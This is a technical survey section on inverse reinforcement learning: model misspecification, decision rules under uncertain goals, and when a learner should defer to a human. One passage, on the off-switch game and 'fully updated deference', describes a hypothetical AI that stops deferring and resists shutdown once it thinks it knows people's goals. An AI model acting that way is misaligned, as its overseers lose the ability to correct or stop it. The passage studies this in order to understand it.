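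An error in the assumed noise level $\beta$ did not harm the maximum-likelihood robot. The formula for a noisily rational person depends only on the ratio of the weights to $\beta$, so doubling the assumed $\beta$ doubles the estimated weights and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. A robot that starts with prior opinions is less robust to this error. For example, suppose the car that expects 80% of drivers to care only about time receives one order for the long road. If it assumes $\beta = 4$, its probability that the driver cares only about time falls to 35% and it obeys. If it assumes $\beta = 16$, it overrules the order. The maximum-likelihood robot would obey in both cases.

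More generally, the maximum-likelihood robot obeys its first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best action. The exceptions are orders that no weights could justify. For example, if three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features, no weights make the middle one the single best choice. Such orders should be rare if the robot has the right features, and Milli and colleagues use this fact to test for missing features.

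In the test, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether a maximum-likelihood robot that had heard only that order would have obeyed it. If the share that passes falls below a set threshold, the robot concludes that its features are inadequate and continues to obey. Otherwise it begins to use its own judgement. This robot earned more than a robot without the test when features were missing and did equally well when they were not.

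However, a robot that lacked one of the ten features would almost always pass this test. Ten actions described by the nine remaining random features are almost always the corners of a nine-dimensional simplex. Each corner is the furthest point in some direction, so each action is best under some weights.

### Which errors in the model do harm

The guarantee that overruling helps on average assumes that the learner has the right model of the expert. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask how far the expert can differ from the model before the learner infers the wrong goal. They consider a learner that has unlimited records of the expert's behavior and finds a reward that explains them exactly under its model. They then compare that reward with the true one.

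If a learner assumes that the expert is perfect, any mistake the expert makes can mislead it. If it instead assumes a noisily rational expert, it will identify the right plans as long as the expert takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. The cause of the remaining mistakes doesn't matter. A driver who takes the better road on 60% of mornings meets this condition, even if her other choices follow a pattern that the noise formula doesn't describe. A driver who falsely believes that the better road is closed doesn't meet it, because she takes the worse road on most mornings.

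The theorem implies that, in this setting, the learner's own plan is always to do what the expert does most often in each situation, so a clone that picks the most frequent recorded action would behave identically. Inferring a goal adds something when situations share features, as they do in the model of Milli and colleagues, because the expert's choices at one junction then provide information about the next. It may also help in a new environment, but Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee a good plan there. Two rewards can fit the same behaviour on the old roads but lead to different routes on new ones.

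They also find that assuming the wrong noise level is harmless, even for the full ranking of policies. This is consistent with the example of the car that starts with a prior, because unlimited data outweigh any prior. With few demonstrations, the assumed noise level matters. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, list as a limitation that the analysis relies on unlimited data.

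None of the standard models tolerates an error about how the expert discounts the future. A discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 means that a reward one step later counts 99% as much. To see why the exact value matters, give each situation $s$ an arbitrary score $\Phi(s)$, and add the following bonus to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The first term of each bonus cancels the second term of the next, so the total depends only on where the trip began. The bonuses therefore can't change the expert's behaviour, and a learner can't tell from that behaviour whether they are part of the reward. But if the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the true one is 0.98, the terms no longer cancel, and $0.01 \times \Phi(s')$ is left over at every step. If $\Phi(s') = 1{,}000$, arriving at $s'$ appears to be worth an extra 10 points. Because $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily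 large, any error in the discount factor, however small, can be unsafe.

Mistakes about the world have a similar effect. Suppose a learner believes the short road is clear on 90% of mornings. If a reward adds 100 points on clear mornings and subtracts 900 on jammed ones, the learner would expect it to average zero and think it has no bearing on which road to take. But if the road is clear on only 89% of mornings, the same reward averages −10.

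These errors may never show while the learner stays in the expert's environment and has no limits on the rewards it considers. The learner plans with the same wrong discount or map that it used to infer the reward, so the two mistakes cancel and its plan matches the expert's most common choice. If somebody corrects the map or moves the learner elsewhere, the mistakes may no longer cancel, so even a more accurate map can lead to a worse plan.

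*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the damage on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. Even an arbitrarily small error in the discount or the map can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one. If the two rewards are pictured as arrows, a distance of 0.5 is a 60-degree angle between them.

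A tiny change in the observed behaviour can increase the distance even more, bringing it close to 1. A driver with $\beta = 4$ who gains a hundredth of a minute from the short road will take it on 50.06% of mornings. If she gained that much from the long road instead, she would take the short one on 49.94%. No one could tell the two drivers apart from a realistic set of records, although their preferences are opposite. However, the scale does not account for the size of the preferences, and either driver would lose less than a second by taking the wrong road.

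### How bad the errors usually are

These theorems show that a very wrong reward can fit the evidence, but not how often a learner would choose one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) covers both the worst case and more typical ones.

In Hong and colleagues' worst case, the expert differs from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, yet the inferred reward is badly wrong. Their example has an expert who chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a learner that has seen one choice. The expert follows the noise formula except when her reward parameter is almost zero. She is then a billion times more likely than the formula predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around the recorded choice. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes her overall behaviour, but it makes the recorded choice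 overwhelming evidence that her parameter is near zero. A learner that doesn't know about the quirk will infer a different value. Hong and colleagues consider such an expert unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur exactly at the recorded choice.

They obtain a much better result for experts whose behaviour responds smoothly to the reward. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises must not become attractive again as it rises further. Under this condition,

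$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true reward parameters, and $c$ measures how sharply behaviour differs between nearby rewards. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, averaged over the situations the expert visits. If the learner thinks a driver takes the short road on 88% of mornings and she actually takes it on 80%, $D$ is about 0.026. With $c = 1$, the average squared error is then at most 0.052. A better model of the expert therefore lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward.

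The limit can still be very loose. When the expert has a false picture of how the world works, Hong and colleagues show that

$$D \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward for one step and $\Delta_P$ the largest error in the expert's picture. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.001 allows $D$ to reach 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, it allows $D$ to reach 80, which is no practical assurance at all.

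Their tests gave milder results than this formula might suggest. In three simulated grids, the expert chose between a nearby reward and a larger, more distant one. Some experts underestimated the 30% chance of slipping sideways, while others cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, the experts misjudged their engines or had not finished training. In all these cases, small errors in the model of the expert led to small errors in the inferred reward.

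Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on the pooled records to stand in for a typical player, then gave the learner a series of models ranging from a near-perfect player to the clone. The closer the model was to the clone, the more accurately the learner inferred where the players were trying to land. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers built the series to end at the correct model, whereas designers rarely know which changes would bring a model closer to the correct one.

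Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error, because two rewards can have nearly equal parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real problems. This assumption explains much of the disagreement, because it rules out adding the bonuses that leave behaviour unchanged but make a small error in the discount so damaging.

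A designer can impose the assumption by allowing only a few simple rewards, as in the landing game. But a short list is more likely to leave out something the expert cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, that error made obedience the better choice. A longer list is more likely to include the true reward, but also many false ones that fit the expert's behaviour equally well, and the designer can't work out the right length from that behaviour alone.

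### Misreading what the expert knows and plans

In a post on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe mistakes a learner might make when learning from ordinary people. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours concludes that she wanted a walk. If it then plans her afternoon, it will include more walks past closed cafés.

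They also simulate Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last one. A learner that allows for random mistakes, but not for procrastination, becomes very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the paper. If it managed her calendar, it would cancel the work. When she finally writes the paper, the learner attributes her behaviour mostly to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate. A second learner that allows for procrastination from the start never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

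A learner can make this kind of error even when its hypothesis predicts the expert's behavior well. If someone spends 99 days on dull work to reach a goal on day 100, the hypothesis that she enjoys dull work predicts 99% of her days correctly. A hypothesis that includes the goal but gets a few details of the work wrong may score lower. Copying her on any of the first 99 days would do no harm, but a learner that planned from the inferred preference for dull work would do that work forever and skip the goal.

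Experts may also improve while the learner watches. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated an expert who was still learning to cross a small grid. The learner considered 25 possible rewards and initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. If it treated the expert's skill as fixed, that probability had barely risen after 181 demonstrations. The early attempts misled it most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. A learner that allowed for improvement did well in most cases, even when it was wrong about how the expert learned.

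An expert's early mistakes can also be informative if the learner recognises them as mistakes. In another test, the expert would have settled into the same habits under all four candidate rewards, so the learner could not identify the true reward by watching a settled expert. It could do so by watching an expert who was still learning, because she changed her behaviour after good and bad results.

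### When a learner stops deferring

Where the expert is present, a learner can propose a departure and let her veto it. The *off-switch game* models a robot with three options: act immediately, do nothing, or propose the action to a person who can stop it. Let $U$ be the action's value to her, which she knows and the robot doesn't, and let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she allows it. If doing nothing is worth zero, the robot should defer when

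$$\mathbb{E}[\,U\,\pi(U)\,] > \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

A person who never errs allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive. Her veto only prevents harm, so deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative.

Suppose the short road saves a driver eight minutes on most mornings, but adds thirty when she has to drop her child at a school on the long road. If the car is 90% sure that this is an ordinary morning, taking the short road without asking saves $0.9 \times 8 - 0.1 \times 30 = 4.2$ minutes on average. Proposing it to a driver who never errs saves 7.2, because she rejects it on school mornings. If she is noisily rational with $\beta = 4$, she sometimes vetoes a good proposal, and the average saving falls to 6.3. If she is noisier, with $\beta = 16$, it falls to 4.1, and the car does slightly better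 by not asking. The car should stop deferring once it is about 97% sure that the morning is ordinary when $\beta = 4$, and about 90% sure when $\beta = 16$.

With enough observation, the car will pass either threshold, which is the basis of the objection from *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which wants AI systems to remain uncertain about human preferences. The essay describes a hypothetical AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. This AI has a reason to ask people about colours but no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips.

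According to the objection, a learner defers only while it expects people's reactions to teach it something about the goal, so it stops deferring once it has learned all it can. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off even earlier, because it expects to do better by watching people, working out their goal and then pursuing it. Giving it doubts that no evidence could settle wouldn't help, because it would average over the possible goals and treat that average as its fixed goal. Exaggerating its uncertainty makes it defer more in the off-switch game, but also makes it less useful.

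Defenders of the approach reply that a learner with a correct model stops deferring only when it no longer needs to. In the model of Milli and colleagues, the fully informed robot still obeys every good order and overrules only the bad ones. Requiring more deference than that would make the learner ignore what it knows. On this view, the real problem is finding a starting set of hypotheses that leads to the right goal, and the objection only restates how hard that is.

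The reply is sound, but it gives up the protection against wrong hypotheses that many supporters of deference wanted. Suppose the driver starts taking the long road to visit her sick father, and the car's hypotheses don't include that reason. The car assigns a 99% probability to her being in a hurry, so it treats her vetoes as slips, even though her objections are most valuable when its model leaves out her reason for them.

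Uncertainty about an expert's goal gives a learner a reason to defer only if the expert's reaction could reduce that uncertainty and change the learner's plan. Another reply, that a learner should never become certain because behaviour rarely identifies a single goal, therefore doesn't show that it should always defer. A learner with a fixed set of recordings has no such reason to defer once it has analysed them, because no further reaction will come. If its model is wrong, nobody will object before it acts.

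Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards obedience only for now, and their ten-order test suggests how a learner could keep checking its model after it has begun to overrule. If the car is right that the driver cares only about time, and $\beta$ is 4, she should veto the short road on 12% of mornings, so the probability of five vetoes in a row would be about one in 40,000. A car that only compares its existing explanations with each other may still settle on the least bad one. If it also checks whether *any* of them makes the vetoes reasonably likely, it can conclude that its model is wrong and go back to following her.

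## Choosing an action when several goals fit the demonstrations

A learner may have to act before it knows which of several goals the expert has, even after studying every demonstration. Its choice then depends on its decision rule as well as the evidence, and two rules that both sound cautious can lead to opposite choices.

Most of these rules begin by summarising each policy as a list of totals. The *feature expectations* of a policy $\pi$ are the expected discounted totals of the features that the reward weighs:

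$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

Here $\phi(s_t)$ lists the features of the situation at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a route crosses speed bumps at steps 2 and 5, its speed-bump total is 0.81 + 0.59 = 1.40. A goal is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature, and a policy's expected reward under that goal is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, the sum of each total times its weight. Once a learner knows a policy's totals, it can score that policy under any goal without simulating the policy again.

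### Three rules on two routes

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, describe an expert who can take a top route or a bottom route and takes the top one. The learner has two candidate goals:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top route (the expert's) | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Bottom route | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Gain from switching to the bottom route | −10 | +20 | −10 |

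One option is to maximise expected reward, weighting each goal $w_i$ by its probability $p_i$:

$$\max_\pi \sum_i p_i\, w_i \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

If $p$ is the probability of goal 1, the top route earns $100p + 70(1-p)$ on average and the bottom route earns 90. The learner therefore departs from the expert when $p$ is below 2/3.

A learner that maximises worst-case reward ignores the probabilities and judges each policy by the goal under which it does worst:

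$$\max_\pi \min_{w \in C} \; w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

$C$ is the set of goals that the learner considers possible. The top route guarantees 70 and the bottom route guarantees 90, so this learner departs from the demonstrations even if goal 1 is almost certainly right.

A learner can also maximise its worst-case gain over the expert, whose feature expectations are $\mu_E$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{w \in C} \; w \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\big)$$

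The bottom route would gain 20 under goal 2 but lose 10 under goal 1, so its worst-case gain is −10. Following the expert gains zero under both goals, so this learner stays on the top route even if goal 2 is almost certainly right.

Maximising worst-case reward can therefore lead a learner to leave the expert's route. A learner that maximises worst-case gain over the expert is more inclined to follow, because it leaves only for a plan that does better than the expert's under every goal in $C$. Each extra goal makes that condition harder to meet. If the learner maximises worst-case reward instead, an extra goal can make it more or less likely to depart. For example, a third goal that gives the top route 60 and the bottom route 50 would send it back to the top route.

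Worst-case reward also changes when a constant is added to all the rewards under one goal. Suppose goal 2 includes a bonus of 50 for finishing the trip by any route. The bonus can't affect anyone's choice of route, so no demonstration could reveal it. But it raises the scores under goal 2 to 120 and 140, so goal 1 becomes the worst case for both routes. The learner now prefers the top route, which scores 100 under goal 1, to the bottom route, which scores 90. The bonus doesn't change the worst-case gain or the threshold of 2/3 for expected reward, because both depend only on differences between the routes.

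Expected reward has a different weakness, since it works only if all the goals share a scale. Doubling every score under goal 2 would raise the threshold from 2/3 to 4/5. Researchers often fix the scale by convention, such as requiring the sizes of the weights to add up to one.

### How much error to allow the expert

Huang and colleagues prefer worst-case reward, and they build the set $C$ from the expert's behaviour. A goal is *consistent* with the expert if the expert's policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score under it:

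$$w \cdot \mu_E \;\ge\; w \cdot \mu(\pi) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

The top route is best under goal 1 and falls 20 short of the best route under goal 2, so both goals are consistent when $\varepsilon$ is 25. An engineer who trusts the expert more would choose a smaller $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ below 20, the learner would discard goal 2.

Even then, the learner may still depart from the expert, because the set also contains blends of the two goals. A blend with weight $\lambda$ on goal 1 scores the top route at $70 + 30\lambda$ and the bottom route at 90. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the worst consistent blend gives goal 1 a weight of about 63% and scores the top route at 89. The learner therefore takes the bottom route, accepting a possible loss of 10 to protect against a loss of 1. The two routes tie only at $\varepsilon = 0$, as they should given the earlier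 proof that a perfect expert's choice is at least as good as any alternative.

Huang and colleagues treat finding the best policy as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an adversary chooses a goal consistent with the demonstrations. They prove that the game can be solved exactly in polynomial time if the learner can plan efficiently for any single goal. In each round of their more practical method, the learner plans for the sum of the goals chosen so far, and the adversary picks the consistent goal that is worst for the learner's past plans, with random noise added to both choices. After the last round, the learner picks one of its plans at random. The gap between the method's guarantee and the best possible one shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

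The same approach can combine demonstrations from several experts, even if they worked in different places. Each expert's demonstrations rule out some goals, and the learner keeps the goals that fit them all. If no goals remain, the engineer has allowed at least one expert too little error or left out a feature.

### Matching the expert's feature totals

In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed that a learner who doesn't know the weights should try to match the expert's feature expectations. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, explain why this works. If the sizes of the true weights $w^*$ add up to no more than one, then

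$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert_2$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary distance between the two lists of totals. If the learner's totals differ from the expert's by 0.3 on one feature and 0.4 on another, the distance is 0.5, so the two policies' rewards differ by at most 0.5 whatever the goal. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) tightens this limit to the largest single difference, which is 0.4 here, because the worst goal would put all its weight on that feature.

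To find a matching policy, the learner repeatedly looks for a reward that separates its current behaviour from the expert's, then plans for that reward. It ends up with a mixture of policies whose average feature totals are close to the expert's. The learner doesn't need to copy individual actions, so it can match an expert who drives at medium speed by driving fast on half its trips and slowly on the other half. That is harmless if the reward depends only on average speed. But if the expert was avoiding speeding fines and no feature records them, matching the expert's averages doesn't guarantee that the learner will avoid fines too.

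Syed and Schapire point out that a learner matching the expert will perform close to the expert's level, whether the expert is good or bad.

When the learner doesn't know which features are good, maximizing its worst-case gain over the expert leads it to match the expert's feature totals. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) describes Abbeel and Ng's set of goals as a ball, which contains the opposite of every goal in it. Any plan whose totals differ from the expert's is therefore worse than the expert's plan under some goal. The largest possible loss is proportional to the distance between the totals, so the learner does best by matching them. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) makes the same connection in terms of how often each policy visits each situation.

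### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire remove the upper limit by restricting the set of goals. They require every weight to be zero or positive and the weights to add up to one. The designer must therefore define each feature so that more of it is never worse. For example, a driving feature might record the *absence* of a collision.

The learner then plays a game against an adversary that chooses the weights to minimise the learner's gain over the expert. Syed and Schapire prove that the best worst-case gain, $v^*$, is never negative. By the minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't change the value of such a game, so they can let the adversary choose its weights first. For any fixed weights, some policy does at least as well as the expert.

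If some policy has higher totals than the expert on every feature, $v^*$ is positive. For example, suppose the expert in the two-route problem takes a third route worth 80 under goal 1 and 70 under goal 2. Switching to the bottom route gains 10 under goal 1 and 20 under goal 2, while switching to the top route gains 20 under goal 1 and nothing under goal 2. Taking the top route on a third of trips and the bottom route on the rest gains 13.3 on average under either goal, so the learner beats the expert without finding out which goal is right.

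To solve larger problems, Syed and Schapire keep a weight for each feature. In every round, the learner plans the best policy for the current weights and compares its totals with the expert's. It then shifts weight away from features on which it is ahead and towards those on which it is behind. The final policy picks at random from the policies of all the rounds. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$ for $k$ features, compared with $k \ln k$ for feature matching. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the policy earns at least

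$$w^* \cdot \mu_E + v^* - \varepsilon$$

with high probability, where $\varepsilon$ is now a small error that the engineer chooses.

One test of the new method used a simulated car on a three-lane motorway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert always drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. Feature matching reproduced the expert's speed and collision rate, while the new method drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, collided 2.23 times per second and often left the road. Feature matching copied this behaviour too, while the new method drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

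The guarantee accounts for only part of this success. The fast expert already drove at top speed, so nobody could do better under a goal that values only speed, and $v^*$ was zero. The drop in collisions was therefore more than the theorem promised. In the other test, the learner behaved just as it did with no expert, which suggests that its good driving came from what the designers had told it about the features.

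A designer who isn't sure whether a feature is good can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero and makes the learner mimic the expert. The river view is probably good or irrelevant to every driver, but some drivers like a busy road and others hate it. A car that treats traffic as bad may rate its own route as better than the driver's, even when the driver likes traffic.

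### Balancing the average against the worst outcomes

Worst-case rules give an absurd goal as much influence as a likely one, while expected reward can accept a small chance of disaster. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two approaches in a method called BROIL. The learner first samples many goals from its posterior, then chooses the policy that maximises

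$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi]$$

Here $\psi$ is the policy's score under a sampled goal, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the importance of the average. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average score over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the probability. Its exact definition also covers a finite list of goals:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi] = \max_\sigma \left(\sigma - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, \sigma - \psi)]}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

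If goal 1 has a probability of 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the worst 40% of outcomes on the top route are the 20% in which it earns 70 and another 20% in which it earns 100, for an average of 85. The formula gives the same answer at $\sigma = 100$, since $100 - (0.2 \times 30)/0.4 = 85$.

The score $\psi$ can be either the policy's total reward or its gain over the expert. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the two versions respond to caution in opposite ways in the two-route example:

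| Probability of goal 1 | Average reward, top and bottom | Departs when $\psi$ is total reward | Departs when $\psi$ is gain over the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94 and 90 | If $\lambda$ is below 0.83 | Never |
| 0.5 | 85 and 90 | Always | If $\lambda$ is above 0.67 |

When goal 1 has a probability of 0.8, the top route has the higher average reward, but its worst 5% of outcomes all give 70. A learner that evaluates total reward scores the top route at $94\lambda + 70(1-\lambda)$, so it chooses the bottom route's certain 90 unless $\lambda$ is high. A learner that evaluates gain has no reason to switch to the bottom route, because switching loses 4 on average and 10 in the worst case. When goal 1 has a probability of 0.5, switching gains 5 on average but still loses 10 in the worst outcomes, so its score is $5\lambda - 10(1-\lambda)$. More caution therefore moves the learner away from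 the expert if it evaluates total reward, but keeps it closer if it evaluates gain.

Brown and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small grid of red and white cells. The expert's single demonstration crossed only white cells to the exit, so it didn't show how bad the red ones were, or whether the learner should cross them when starting from a corner the expert never visited. They sampled 2,000 goals and set $\alpha$ to 0.95. A learner that optimized only the average ($\lambda = 1$) took a shortcut through red cells, while one that optimized only the worst gains ($\lambda = 0$) avoided red completely. A learner that optimized only the worst total rewards took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells also carried a penalty under some sampled goals and a longer path crossed more of them.

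That last learner also departed from the expert in a situation the demonstration did cover, which it could do because the model allowed for occasional mistakes by the expert. When Brown and colleagues assumed a more reliable expert, the learner matched every demonstrated action.

They also tested BROIL without demonstrations, on a factory machine whose neglect is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. A learner that optimized only the average outcome never replaced any parts, while one that optimized only the worst 1% of outcomes always replaced them on the oldest machines and sometimes on younger ones. Intermediate settings greatly improved the worst outcomes and made the average only slightly worse. An engineer might choose a low $\lambda$ for a car and a higher one for a vacuum cleaner, though a car that considered only the worst outcomes might never join a busy motorway.

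In the grid, BROIL beat two earlier methods on both the average and the worst outcomes. Brown and colleagues measured these outcomes under the learner's own posterior, so their test measures how well BROIL optimises for the sampled goals, not whether those goals include the right one. They also caution that the method doesn't guarantee safety. Sampling the goals takes a lot of computation, because it usually requires solving a planning problem many times. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous actions and to environments whose workings the learner doesn't know, and reports significant improvements over other methods when demonstrations are few and ambiguous.

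An engineer can use the same kind of samples to check a policy before anyone relies on it. Brown and Niekum compare the policy with the best possible plan under each sampled goal, sort the losses from smallest to largest, and use one near the end of the list as a limit. With 2,000 independent samples, they can be 95% confident that the loss is no greater than the 1,916th smallest for at least 95% of the posterior. In their example, a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients could ask for more demonstrations if this limit were too high. The limit doesn't measure how bad the remaining 5% could be, which is one reason BROIL averages over the worst outcomes instead.

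Judging a policy by how far it falls short of the best plan for each goal can again change which choice looks cautious. In the two-route example, the top route falls short by 20 if goal 2 is right, and the bottom route falls short by 10 if goal 1 is right. A learner choosing between them to limit its largest shortfall would therefore depart from the expert and take the bottom route.

### Features the expert never met

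A learner cannot tell from an expert's behaviour how the expert values a feature that was absent from every situation and every available alternative. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for a learner that receives a written reward function instead of demonstrations. In its example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function gives it no sensible score, and the robot may drive into it.

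Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants in the places she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward the better it makes the robot behave there. The robot's posterior over the true weights is then

$$P(w \mid \text{written reward}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(w \cdot \tilde\mu / \beta)}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

where $\tilde\mu$ holds the feature totals of a robot that follows the written reward in the training environment. $P(w)$ is the probability before seeing that reward, $\beta$ is the engineer's noise level (the original paper multiplies by $\beta$ instead), and $Z(w)$ adjusts for all the other rewards she could have written. If no training route crosses lava, its total in $\tilde\mu$ is zero. Its weight then has no effect on how well a goal explains Alice's reward, so the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

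Demonstrations and written rewards are closely related in this approach. As an approximation, the robot can work out how it would behave in training under Alice's reward, treat that behaviour as an expert's demonstration, and apply ordinary IRL. The more it trusts Alice, the more of these demonstrations it assumes it has seen.

A robot that is unsure about lava may still cross it. Suppose a shortcut over one patch of lava saves 5 points, and the robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −20, 0 or +20. The shortcut gains 5 points on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round, because the shortcut could lose 15 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine their posterior with risk-averse planning, and report that the robot does substantially better than one that takes the reward literally.

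The same combination helps when two clues conflict. In one of their examples, two sensors always agree during training about where the target is, and Alice's reward depends on only one of them. In the test, one sensor detects a target in some cells where the other detects grass. The literal robot goes to these cells, while the cautious one goes to a target that both sensors identify.

Huang and colleagues obtained similar behaviour from demonstrations. Their expert moved around a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain, and the learner then had to cross a 50-by-50 grid that also had a fifth. The learner favoured the same terrains as the expert and completely avoided the new one, unlike a comparison learner that assigned the new terrain a random reward. When its moves sometimes went astray, it also kept further away from the unknown terrain. But it would have avoided the new terrain even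 if that had been the best surface on the map, because the demonstrations did not rule out the lowest possible weight for it.

A second expert can reduce this excess caution. In another test by Huang and colleagues, the learner balanced a pole on a moving cart, with an unfamiliar block on either side of the track. One expert worked with only the left block and kept away from it. A learner given only this expert's demonstrations avoided both blocks and stayed in a narrow range near the centre. The other expert worked with only the right block and moved towards it. A learner given both experts' demonstrations inferred that the right block was harmless and used more of the track.

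Huang and colleagues suggest that the worst-case planning in *Inverse Reward Design* may be too pessimistic because it can assume a different worst goal at each step. Suppose a route has two stretches, worth 10 and 0 under one goal and 0 and 10 under another. The route is worth 10 under either goal, but a learner that takes the worst score for each stretch values it at 0.

Another method subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the sampled goals. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares planning for the worst of 100 sampled rewards with subtracting 100 times their variance. The variance penalty counts rewards above the average as heavily as rewards below it. If a cell is equally likely to be worth 10 or 30, its variance is 100 and its penalty is 10,000, so the learner would avoid the cell even though it is good under every goal the learner considers.

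Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to any feature throughout the training environment leaves their posterior unchanged. Worst-case reward depends on a zero point that the evidence therefore can't determine, so a designer has to choose one. The designer could measure each plan against the expert's plan, but an expert who never encountered the new feature may have no plan that the learner can follow. If snow covers every road, for example, the car can't avoid snow by staying close to the driver's usual route.

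### Assuming a simple goal instead of a simple expert

Foster and colleagues prove their guarantees for cloning by assuming that the expert's policy belongs to a limited class. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) instead assume only that the true reward belongs to a limited class. They have in mind supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers train a language model on questions and experts' good answers. A mathematics problem may have millions of acceptable solutions, but the model needs to produce only one.

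In the simplest version, the reward is a marking rule that labels each answer correct or incorrect. Suppose there are ten questions with three correct answers each, and each expert picks evenly from some or all of the correct answers to each question. There are seven possible sets of correct answers to pick from per question, so a single marking rule allows $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, different expert policies. Describing what counts as correct can therefore be far easier than describing how a particular expert answers.

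Cloning can fail under this weaker assumption. Joshi and colleagues consider a strict rule that accepts only the answer 0 and a lenient rule that accepts 0 or 1. The strict rule is the correct one, so the expert always answers 0, which fits both rules. If the clone's policy class contains every policy that is correct under either rule, a clone that predicts the records perfectly may still answer 1 to a new question. If nearly all the test questions are new, it may score close to zero. A learner that instead chose the answer both rules accept would never make a mistake.

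Limiting the clone to one policy per marking rule does not solve the problem. Suppose the clone models the expert as choosing evenly among the answers a rule accepts. The true rule accepts eleven answers to a question and a false rule accepts ten. They share only one answer, which the expert always gives. That answer has probability 1/11 under the true rule and 1/10 under the false one, so the clone picks the false rule. It then chooses evenly among that rule's ten answers and is correct only 10% of the time.

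Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that starts by giving every marking rule equal weight. For each question, it adds up the weights of the rules that accept each answer and gives the answer with the highest total. It then sees a correct answer from the expert. It discards every rule that rejects the expert's answer, and doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's. It does this without ever finding out whether its own answer was right.

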